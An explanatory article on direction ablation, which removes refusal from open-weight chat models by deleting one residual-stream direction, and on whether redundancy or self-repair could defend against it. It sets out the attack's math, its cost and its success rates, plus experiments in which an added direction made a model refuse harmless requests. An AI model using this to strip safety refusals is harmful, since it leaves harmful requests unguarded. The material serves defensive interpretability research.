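# Redundancy and self-repair as defenses against direction ablation

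## What direction ablation does to a model

Direction ablation removes a behavior from a language model by editing the model's internal numbers, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. While it processes a text, the model keeps a long vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and some trained behaviors depend on how far that vector extends along one particular direction. Direction ablation sets that component to zero and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The best-studied target is refusal, the trained tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. Removing refusal by building the ablation permanently into the weights is called "abliteration".

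Redundancy is a possible defense because neural networks often keep working after an experimenter switches off a part of them. A behavior that sits in several places might survive the deletion of one. Whether it would depends on exactly what direction ablation deletes, which takes a little linear algebra to explain.

### The residual stream

Most of today's chat models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and each layer then adds its output to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no computation itself and the layers influence one another only through it.

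Two kinds of component write to the stream. An attention head moves information from one token position to another; several heads work in parallel within an attention layer, and their outputs add up. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a bank of artificial neurons. With h for the stream at one position, a layer does this:

h̃ = h + Attention(h at this and all earlier positions)

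h_next = h̃ + MLP(h̃)

The equations leave out layer normalization, a rescaling of the vector before a component reads it.

Each component ends in a matrix multiplication whose result is added directly to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists until a later component actively cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128, so two heads can write to separate parts of the stream without interfering. With this much room, a model could conceivably store a behavior more than once.

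### A behavior as a direction

Many researchers suspect that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. If r is a unit vector (a vector of length one), the dot product r·h, called the projection, measures how far the activation h extends along r. For a well-chosen r, this number tracks whether a concept is present. Earlier work reported such directions for sentiment, humor and truth, among others.

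The usual estimate of r is the difference-in-means direction. Average the activations over one class of prompts, average them over a contrasting class, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

d = mean(h | class A) − mean(h | class B),  r = d / ‖d‖

The unscaled vector d carries two pieces of information: which way the averages differ and by how much. Deletion uses only the first.

Suppose the residual stream has only three dimensions, and the average activation is (4, 5, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is d = (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the unit vector is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The projection onto r is 6.4 for the harmful average and 1.4 for the harmless one.

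### Deleting the direction

Direction ablation replaces each activation h by

h' = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h measures the extent of h along r, and multiplying it by r turns that number back into a vector. Subtracting this vector from h leaves h', which has no extent along r because r·h' = r·h − (r·r)(r·h) = 0. Everything perpendicular to r stays the same.

In the toy model, the activation h = (2, 6, 7) has a projection onto r of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6. Ablation subtracts 6r = (3.6, 4.8, 0), which leaves h' = (−1.6, 1.2, 7). The third coordinate doesn't change because r has no component along it. The same formula turns both class averages into (0.16, −0.12, 1). They become equal because r is by construction the only direction in which they differed. Individual activations can still differ in other directions.

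Direction ablation removes the component along r at every token position, after every attention layer and every MLP layer, because after a single deletion the next layer could write the same content back. Later layers never receive a vector with a component along r.

There is a permanent form, weight orthogonalization, which changes the model's weights and needs no intervention while the model runs. Let W be the matrix with which a component writes to the stream. The edited matrix is

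W' = (I − r rᵀ)W

where I is the identity matrix and r rᵀ is the matrix that picks out a vector's part along r. Each column of W loses its part along r, so the component can no longer write in that direction, whatever its input.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, proved that the two forms have the same effect, and the argument is short. Compare a model whose activations someone ablates while it runs with a model whose weights someone has edited. Both start from an embedding with no extent along r. Suppose that at some later point both still hold the same h, with r·h = 0. The next component then reads the same input in both models and computes the same internal result t. In the first model the stream becomes h + Wt, and the deletion turns this into

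h + Wt − r(r·h) − r(r·Wt) = h + (I − r rᵀ)Wt = h + W't

because r·h is zero. That is exactly what the second model computes directly. The two therefore agree after this component, hence after the next one, and so on to the output.

The proof requires editing everything that writes to the residual stream: the embeddings (including positional embeddings, if the model has them), the output matrices of the attention and MLP layers, and any constant terms these layers add. If one component is left unedited, whatever it writes along r stays in the stream, where later layers can read it.

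For example, suppose the toy activation (2, 6, 7) is the sum of an embedding (1, 0, 3), an attention output (0, 2, 1) and an MLP output (1, 4, 3). Their projections on r are 0.6, 1.6 and 3.8, which add up to the 6 found above. Removing the r component from each vector gives (0.64, −0.48, 3), (−0.96, 0.72, 1) and (−1.28, 0.96, 3), which again sum to (−1.6, 1.2, 7). Editing only the MLP layer would have left a projection of 2.2 from the embedding and attention output.

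### The refusal experiments

Research on direction ablation in its present form begins with Arditi and colleagues. They studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a single difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless instructions. They then ran two tests.

Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction to test whether models need it to refuse. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, which covered areas such as malware, fraud and harassment. After ablation, refusal rates dropped across the models and their answers became unsafe. The researchers checked each answer for stock refusal phrases and used a separate model to classify harmful content, because a model can stop using those phrases and still produce nothing dangerous. For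 example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, one ablated model agreed to help but then explained that the Earth is round.

The addition test used 100 harmless instructions, which the models normally answer. Adding the unscaled vector d to the stream at one layer made the models refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Together, the two results support the claim that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, at least in these models and on these prompts.

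Exact figures for the permanent weight edit come from a standard set of 159 harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of requests that a model answers harmfully.

| Model | Unaltered | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
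| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

The Llama-2 rows are odd because, with the default system prompt, the edited models still mostly failed to give harmful answers, even though they could no longer write along the refusal direction. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request, and Llama-2's default one tells the model to avoid harmful content. The wording alone does not explain the result, because edited Qwen models given the same prompt stayed at 75.5 and 78.0 percent. Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 may respond more to system prompts, but they leave the question open. The result is a small hint that some models can behave safely without using this direction. It offers defenders little practical protection, since an attacker who controls the model can leave out the system prompt.

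Later models were no more resistant to ablation. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. Before ablation, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9 percent of the English prompts, Qwen2.5 7B with 9.6 percent and Gemma 2 9B with 0.4 percent. After ablation of a direction computed from prompts in a single language (German, Chinese or Thai), compliance was near or above 90 percent in every language where the models had refused reliably. This suggests that training had not given each language its own refusal mechanism, since separate mechanisms should have survived the ablation of a direction computed from another language.

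The edit usually has little effect on the model's other abilities. In the original experiments, scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests fell by less than one percentage point on average, though Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on a test of grade-school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where all 13 models got worse, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues note that many of its questions, such as those about conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to topics that models refuse. Part of the loss also seems to come from a rough estimate of the direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging, which reduced the TruthfulQA loss by 40 percent on average.

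A more serious exception is Phi-4-Mini. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) measured a loss of 22.4 points on general knowledge and 28.1 on mathematics when they removed the direction from every component upstream of their chosen layer. Editing only 38 percent of those components kept both losses within two points and preserved almost all of the effect on refusal. So even where the direction is entangled with the model's other abilities, an attacker can avoid most of this damage.

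Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and left open what the direction means. It might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. Later work still uses the attack but has found more than one direction involved in refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that each control refusal, and Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance. Even so, using a single direction computed from a mixture of all eleven turned between 69.5 and 87.1 percent of refused prompts into answers in the three models they tested.

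### Who can carry out the attack

Direction ablation requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker must have the model's weights or be able to alter its activations while it runs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, as would someone who stole the weights of a closed model. A customer who can only send text to a company's server does not have it.

An attacker with that access can make the edit without further training or examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues put the cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than five dollars of computing. The same attacker could instead fine-tune the model on harmful examples, which was already known to remove refusal. A defense against ablation alone would therefore block the cheaper method but leave fine-tuning available.

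An adaptive attacker responds to a defense by estimating the direction again on the defended model, and can repeat the removal. This is a much harder test of the defense than removing a direction computed before the defensive training.

### Three meanings of "redundancy"

Researchers use the word "redundancy" for three different arrangements, and these fare very differently against direction ablation.

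Several attention and MLP layers may write along the same direction r, as the embedding, the attention layer and the MLP layer do in the toy example. Real models work this way to some degree. Siu and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the outputs of individual layers in four models, looking for a small set of layers that would reproduce the full attack. Removing it from between 28 and 48 percent of the upstream components recovered 88 to 101 percent of the effect. Attention layers contributed the most. In Qwen3-4B, two of the selected MLP layers wrote against the refusal direction.

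Siu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, removing the direction only from the components outside that set. The attack success rate was 1.6 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 3.3 percent in Phi-4-Mini, but 17.8 percent in Mistral-Small and 34.6 percent in Qwen3-4B. They interpret the higher rates as a sign that the latter two models encode refusal more redundantly. The results fit at least as well with the idea that refusal in these models depends on the combined contributions of most components, with no backup copy. If the main set were enough to produce refusal by itself, removing the direction from the other components should have changed nothing, but Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to about a third of requests (some of which it may have answered without the ablation).

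*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) examines how refusal can be installed. Two methods ranked the parts of a network by their importance to refusal, and their top 1 percent selections overlapped by only 3 to 6 percent. Editing only the parts in either selection was enough to install refusal. Training could evidently put refusal in many places, but any one trained model may not keep it in all of them at once.

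Copies that write along the same direction r do not protect against direction ablation, because the operation removes the projection on r from the whole residual stream, however many components wrote it. This redundancy helps only when individual components are lost.

**Copies along several directions.** Here the behavior can also run through a second unit direction s. Ablating r changes the projection on s to

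s·h' = s·h − (s·r)(r·h)

If s is perpendicular to r, the last term vanishes and the copy survives. In the toy model, s could be (0, 0, 1), and the projection of h on it is 7 before and after the ablation. If s and r overlap, the copy gets weaker or stronger, depending on the signs. A copy stored along a separate direction such as s is the only kind that deleting a single direction can fail to remove, and an attacker who finds s can delete it too.

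Wollschläger and colleagues showed that perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, so geometry alone cannot show that a model has a second copy. After r is ablated, later layers compute what they write along s from a residual stream that no longer contains r. A real second copy has to keep working after the first is removed, and the only way to establish this is to remove the first and observe the model.

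A model can repair damage from an ablation even if the intact network holds no second copy of what was removed. Later components change what they write and make up for some of the loss. In the hydra effect, for example, a later attention layer increases its contribution once an earlier one is gone. Repair and stored copies are hard to tell apart from behavior alone, since both preserve it. They differ in the components' outputs, where a stored copy is present before the damage and a repair appears only afterwards. Siu and colleagues ran into this difficulty in their search, because removing one component can change the apparent role of the others.

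The effect of a repair depends on the direction it writes along. Suppose someone silences the MLP layer in the toy model and a later component responds by writing 3.8 units along r. This restores the stream's original projection onto r, so the repair is complete. Under direction ablation, the same response restores nothing, because the ablation also applies to the later component and removes the 3.8 units as soon as they are written.

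## How a network compensates when a component is switched off

When an experimenter switches off part of a language model, the output often changes less than that part's own contribution would suggest, because later components compensate. This self-repair is the main reason to think that a trained behavior could survive an attack on a model's internals. Most experiments on self-repair remove attention heads or whole layers while a model recalls a fact or completes a sentence, which is quite different from removing refusal.

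### Three effects of one ablation

A transformer multiplies its last residual-stream vector by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most likely next token. Since the stream is a sum of the components' outputs, each component adds its own amount to every logit, as long as the final normalization stays fixed.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used this fact to separate three effects of an ablation. The direct effect is the change in a logit when one component's output disappears and all the others keep writing exactly what they wrote before. The total effect is the change when later components are free to respond. The compensatory effect is the sum of the changes in what those later components contribute to the logit. With the normalization fixed,

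total effect = direct effect + compensatory effect

Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct answer. Ablating it has a direct effect of −2.0. If later layers compensate by contributing 1.4 more than before, they recover 70 percent of the loss, and the total effect is −2.0 + 1.4 = −0.6. Someone who looked only at the final output would estimate the layer's contribution at 0.6 instead of 2.0.

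McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. One would naively expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and also deprives later layers of information they may need.

### The hydra effect

The researchers used a model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers that followed the design of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner plays professionally, and tracked the logit of its top answer.

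The researchers ablated a layer using resample ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. Inserting a vector of zeros is simpler, but later layers may never have received anything like that in training, so their response could be an artifact. An output from another prompt is at least something the layer does produce. Any single replacement gave a noisy result, so the researchers averaged over 15.

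In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

Many of the late MLP layers, by contrast, lowered the logit of the top answer in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. This also raised the logit, though no layer had taken over the ablated component's function.

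Across all prompts, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the loss at middle layers. The compensatory effect was most predictable from the direct effect at layer 23, where a straight line accounted for 92 percent of the variance. The slope of the line measures how complete the compensation was. It was below one at every layer past layer 13, so on average the compensation at those layers was incomplete.

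Attention layers contributed more to the compensation when the ablated layer came early, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less. The most regular compensation in the study was therefore hardly a hydra effect in the strict sense, where one attention layer contributes more to replace another. Ablating the earliest layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones, presumably because these layers mainly produce inputs for later ones.

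### Erasure and repair

The two responses can be hard to tell apart from the output alone, as a pair of toy equations in the same study makes clear. Let u be the input and let a component x simply copy it, so that x = u. A later component f sees both, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

Erasure is the rule f = −x. Self-repair is the rule that f = 0 as long as x = u, and f = u otherwise. For u = 2, an experimenter who sets x to zero observes the following:

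| Rule | f, intact | y, intact | f, after x = 0 | y, after x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The ablation leaves y unchanged under both rules, so its total effect is zero. Under erasure, however, the signal would not reach the output even without the ablation.

Erasure in real models is usually partial. For example, the attention layer might add 2.0 to a logit and a later MLP layer might subtract 1.4, for a net contribution of 0.6. Ablating the attention layer removes the 2.0 and also stops the MLP layer from subtracting 1.4, so the logit falls by only 0.6. The apparent repair is 70 percent, as in the first example, but none of the original signal is left. Less suppression can still help an answer that has other support, but it can't replace a behavior's only source. A large compensatory effect therefore doesn't by itself show that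 a behavior is protected.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

The clearest case of components taking over for one that is switched off was published in 2022, a year before the hydra effect was named. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

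They traced most of this ability to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, the S-inhibition heads, write a signal that steers attention away from "John". Three name mover heads near the end of the network then attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. They measured success by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over many such sentences.

Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences about three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They then searched for heads that now affected the output directly, found several new ones, and called the eight strongest Backup Name Mover Heads.

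Before the knockout, only four of the eight heads closely resembled the original three name movers. Of the others, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one favored the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. The researchers also found two heads that pushed the output away from the correct name, and guessed that these might keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

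The finding held up when Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the knockout with their own prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, a drop of about 11 percent, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. These heads therefore already supported the right answer in the intact model, and their support roughly tripled when the name movers were removed.

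Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backup heads' response preserved the model's performance. After removing the name movers, they froze the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model so that they could not respond to the removal. The logit difference dropped by a further 0.57.

The backup heads respond specifically to the loss of name moving, rather than to any damage of similar size. The researchers ranked all remaining heads by how much more each one mattered after a given ablation. When they removed the true name movers, a backup head ranked above an ordinary head 94 percent of the time. They then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that did the most similar damage at a similar depth. When they removed those sets instead, the figure was 40 percent, no better than chance.

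The evidence for backups elsewhere is weaker. The same ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, which covered four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. On eight models other than GPT-2, the method found heads that helped complete a partial circuit for continuing repeated sequences. These heads helped more than randomly chosen heads on every model, but more than the next most obvious candidates on only five.

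### Repair on ordinary text

Tasks about facts and names are narrow, and removing a whole layer is a heavy intervention. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) therefore ablated single attention heads while models read ordinary text like their training data. They tested several model families, including GPT-2, Llama and Pythia (a set of open models built for research), and ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens.

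Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair by subtracting the change in the head's direct effect from the change in the correct token's logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of every model showed some repair, so it isn't limited to a few tasks. But the amount varied widely around the average. On some tokens the model compensated for almost none of a head's loss, and on others the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without it. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit after ablation. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

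They did identify two mechanisms that account for part of it.

### Rescaling by LayerNorm

Pythia-1B shows self-repair even when heads in its last layer are switched off, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. Only the final normalization, usually LayerNorm or a close relative, could respond to the change. Before the model computes its logits, this step divides the residual stream vector by a number S, which is proportional to the vector's length (for LayerNorm, the length after subtracting the mean).

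A head that strongly promotes the correct token usually writes in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, because other components promote that token too. Remove the head's output and the vector gets shorter. The divisor falls from S to some smaller S′, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains, including the other components' support for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda write the change in the logit as

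Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a token with a logit of 10 and a head that contributes 0.5 of it, and suppose that the ablation makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no component has changed what it writes.

The researchers examined the 2 percent of tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M mattered most. The divisor shrank on 91 percent of these tokens under resample ablation and on all of them when the researchers replaced the head's output with zeros. Across models and layers, they estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. They consider this estimate rough because they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100 percent to keep extreme values from distorting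 the average.

The final rescaling is of little use to a defender. It multiplies all logits by the same factor (constant terms aside), so it can make the model more confident in an answer that still ranks first, but it can't return an answer to first place. It also can't restore a deleted direction, because a projection of zero stays zero at any scale.

Rescaling explains only part of the compensation, however. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization at its original values in GPT-2 Small, the backup heads kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance.

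### Anti-erasure neurons

Rushing and Nanda traced the second mechanism to individual neurons in MLP layers. Such a neuron responds to part of an earlier head's output and counteracts it. Removing the head reduces the neuron's input, so the neuron fires less strongly. With less of this erasure, the logit rises, an effect Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

To find such neurons, they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and picked out, for each token, the neuron that repaired the most. This neuron typically lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so studies of whole layers could easily miss the neurons that lowered it.

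A few neurons account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, where an MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Which neuron did so depended on the prompt. In the Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Roughly 40 percent of neurons also changed their contributions by small amounts that partly canceled out.

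Some attention heads also compensate when a component is switched off. Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a token that earlier components favor, and they lower it less when those components are switched off.

### A reaction to damage, or a response that was always there?

Deleting a component can't show whether the network compensates through a reserve system that switches on when another component fails, as the word "repair" suggests. Deletion compares only two states, intact and ablated, so a component that switches on at a threshold could look identical to one that responds in proportion to its input.

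Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the damage gradually instead. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the claimed fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53 and 57 percent of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons along a scale λ, where +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint, which carries no information about the answer. At each step they measured how much another unit r, further downstream, contributed to the correct verdict. The results fitted a straight line:

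E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The slope γ_r gives the unit's response to the core signal, and own_r is what the unit contributes when that signal is absent. A unit with a negative slope, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, contributes more as the core signal weakens. Of 81 downstream units that the core neurons could influence, 52 were counterweights and 16 had reliably positive slopes. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at intermediate values fairly well, and there was no sign of a threshold at which units switched on.

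Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, a response that is always operating and that ablation only exposes. Their account may also explain some of the noise in earlier studies. Replacing a neuron's value with zero or an average corresponds to a different λ for each prompt, so the researchers in those studies were unknowingly applying uneven amounts of damage.

The claim is broader than the evidence, which comes from one task and one token position, with units chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The group also reports that rescaling explains at most 4.5 percent of the responses it checked. This doesn't refute the earlier 30 percent figure, because pushing a neuron toward its value on an opposite statement doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a head's output often does.

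"Counterweight" also covers two rather different cases, heads that work against the right answer in the intact model and heads that already support it. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the straight line, all with negative slopes, but some of those seven may have supported the right answer in the intact model. The backup heads in Gong and colleagues' replication supported the right answer throughout, and they also had a negative slope, going from 0.57 to 1.68 as a group.

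The relevant measure for a defense is own_r. At λ = 0 the core neurons have the same value on the true and the false statement, so any unit that still helps tell the two apart must get its information by another route. A strong counterweight with own_r near zero can make an ablation look mild without preserving any of that information.

Research on whole layers also suggests that the response is present before any component is switched off. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighboring layers during normal operation. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), a layer's output tended to partly oppose that of the layer just before it. The cosine similarity between the two outputs, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones, averaged about −0.2.

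Patrawala and colleagues then scaled the earlier layer's contribution as it entered the next layer, from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition to it grew and shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer often wrote in the missing layer's direction instead of against it, most strongly in the early part of the network. They caution that such a large change puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that a separate repair mechanism could be operating there.

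Correction between neighbors can't explain all self-repair, though, because no such pattern was found in GPT-2, the model family with the best-documented backups.

### Why networks repair themselves at all

It is odd that networks can compensate for a switched-off component. Nobody ablates a model's heads during ordinary use, so capacity set aside for that would seem wasted.

Self-repair does not require dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step, which teaches the network not to depend on any one of them. Wang and colleagues reasonably suggested that dropout caused the self-repair in GPT-2, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair (the hydra effect) in a model trained without dropout. Dropout may still strengthen self-repair in models that train with it, but neither study tested this.

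McGrath and colleagues proposed an alternative explanation that they call "natural dropout". Training adjusts all the weights at once, so an update might occasionally break a component by accident. A network that could compensate for such damage would have an advantage during training, even if the ability were useless afterwards. They present this as conjecture, and the only support for it so far is that it would explain the puzzle.

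Iterative inference is a more plausible explanation. It holds that each layer updates a provisional answer in the residual stream to reduce the remaining error. On this view, several heads can make the same correction, and once one head has made it, later heads have less to correct. If someone ablates the first head, the error stays in the stream and a later head corrects it, so no part of the network has to detect the damage.

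Rushing and Nanda report several observations that fit this explanation. GPT-2 Medium has a head whose contribution shrinks as they add more of its own output to its input, as if the head detected that its output was already there. In GPT-2 Small, the backup heads move names on some ordinary text even when no component is switched off. They also began to move names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

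The same paper lists evidence against iterative inference. Heads that do very basic work, such as attending to the previous token or continuing a repeated sequence, didn't seem to be repaired. This was an informal impression, though, and Gong and colleagues' later results suggest that heads that continue repeated sequences also have backups. Some mechanisms also need several heads to act in a fixed order, so a later layer has little opportunity to redo a step. Iterative inference probably describes some of what transformers do.

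Self-repair may also have no purpose. Rescaling is a side effect of normalization, and suppression might exist to keep predictions from becoming overconfident, in which case the apparent repair would be incidental. These responses don't require safety training. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in the base versions of their models, before any training as chat assistants, and Patrawala and colleagues saw correction between layers emerge during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5 percent of the way through pretraining and had begun to appear by 21 percent.

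In one experiment, later training changed the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-2 Small on the name task, during which the repair of one name mover head grew roughly linearly and then shifted abruptly. This result covers only one head on one task, but it gives some reason to think that self-repair can be trained deliberately.

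The backup heads are the most encouraging case for a defender, but they depend on a signal that direction ablation may remove. Knocking out the name mover heads leaves the S-inhibition heads' signal in the residual stream, where the backup heads can still read it. An attacker who deletes a direction at every layer could remove a signal like this, and a later head could then take over only if the same information also reached it along another direction.

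## When compensation survives the loss of a direction

A backup component that responds perfectly to damage can still fail to protect a behavior, because direction ablation also deletes whatever the backup writes along the ablated direction. To protect the behavior, the backup has to write along another direction, though this may not be enough.

### A toy model with one backup

Let r and s be perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream. On a harmful request, head A writes 2r. A later component, the reader, makes the model refuse if the total signal it receives exceeds 1. A backup head B sits between them and writes only when r is missing. In the intact model, B writes nothing, the reader receives 2, and the model refuses.

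In case 1, an experimenter removes head A, and ordinary self-repair follows. The projection on r is zero when B reads the stream, so B writes 2r. The reader again receives 2, and the model still refuses.

In case 2, an attacker ablates r everywhere. Head A still writes 2r, but the ablation deletes it at once. B reads the same zero as in case 1, so it writes 2r as it did there, and the ablation deletes that too. The reader receives nothing, so the model answers the request. Measuring B's output before the deletion would still show full compensation.

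In case 3, B writes 2s instead, and the reader adds the projections on r and s. Ablating r does not affect s, so the reader receives 2 and the model refuses. To remove the refusal, the attacker has to ablate s as well.

| Case | Intervention | What B writes | Total at the reader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | none | nothing | 2 | refuses |
| 1 | remove A | 2r | 2 | refuses |
| 2 | ablate r | 2r, deleted | 0 | answers |
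| 3 | ablate r | 2s | 2 | refuses |
| 3 | ablate r and s | 2s, deleted | 0 | answers |

The behavior survives only if B has a trigger that responds to the loss of r, B writes along a different direction, and the reader uses that direction.

Because r is also missing on harmless requests, the model would refuse everything if B responded to that absence alone. B therefore needs another sign that the request is harmful, and this sign must lie along a direction that the ablation leaves in place. The trigger can also be gradual, as in a head whose output shrinks steadily as r·h grows, like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues measured.

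If B had no trigger and wrote 2s on every harmful request, the standard attack would completely remove both signals. The stream would contain 2r + 2s on harmful requests and neither signal on harmless ones, so the difference-in-means direction would be (r + s)/√2, and the combined signal would lie exactly along it. A backup that activates only after r is gone doesn't show up in an estimate made on the intact model, although an adaptive attacker could find it by estimating again after the first ablation.

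B's direction doesn't need to be exactly perpendicular to r. If B writes a vector of length 2 at an angle θ to r, the ablation leaves a part of length 2 sin θ. Assuming the reader gives this part full weight, the total exceeds 1 only if θ is greater than 30 degrees, so the vector's cosine similarity with r must be below about 0.87.

Finally, the reader has to turn s into a refusal without using r to pass the result to later layers, because the ablation would delete that result. The reader in case 3 is also vulnerable to a single ablation by an attacker who works out what it responds to, because its total, r·h + s·h, is √2 times the projection of h on (r + s)/√2.

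### Refusal features that switch on after an ablation

Ordinary chat models do seem to have something like the trigger. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, looked for it in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of vectors from a large dictionary, plus a remainder that the dictionary doesn't capture:

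h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + remainder

Each vector d belongs to one feature, and the number z in front of it is that feature's strength. Most strengths are zero on any one input. To ablate a feature, the researchers set its strength to zero and left the rest of the sum, including the remainder, unchanged.

For each of 861 harmful prompts, they collected the features whose vectors aligned most closely with the refusal direction and, in Gemma, enlarged the set until ablating it made the model answer. They then discarded features that had little effect on the probability of the word "I", which usually begins a refusal, as in "I can't". This left 110 features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Ablating them produced harmful answers to 70 percent of the prompts in Llama and 33 percent in Gemma. Ablating the same number of random active features produced none in Llama and five in Gemma.

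Many of the selected features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on these prompts. Ablating them still mattered, even though their activations were already zero. When the researchers left them out of the ablation, the number of harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. The likely explanation is that these features become active once the others are ablated, and that refusal then depends on them.

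For Llama, this is weaker evidence of a backup than it appears. About 72 percent of the features that reactivated did so at the marker that opens every text. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at the opening marker is the same whatever request follows. A feature that reactivates there is therefore responding to the ablation itself, not to a harmful request, and it may affect refusal only because later positions attend to the marker.

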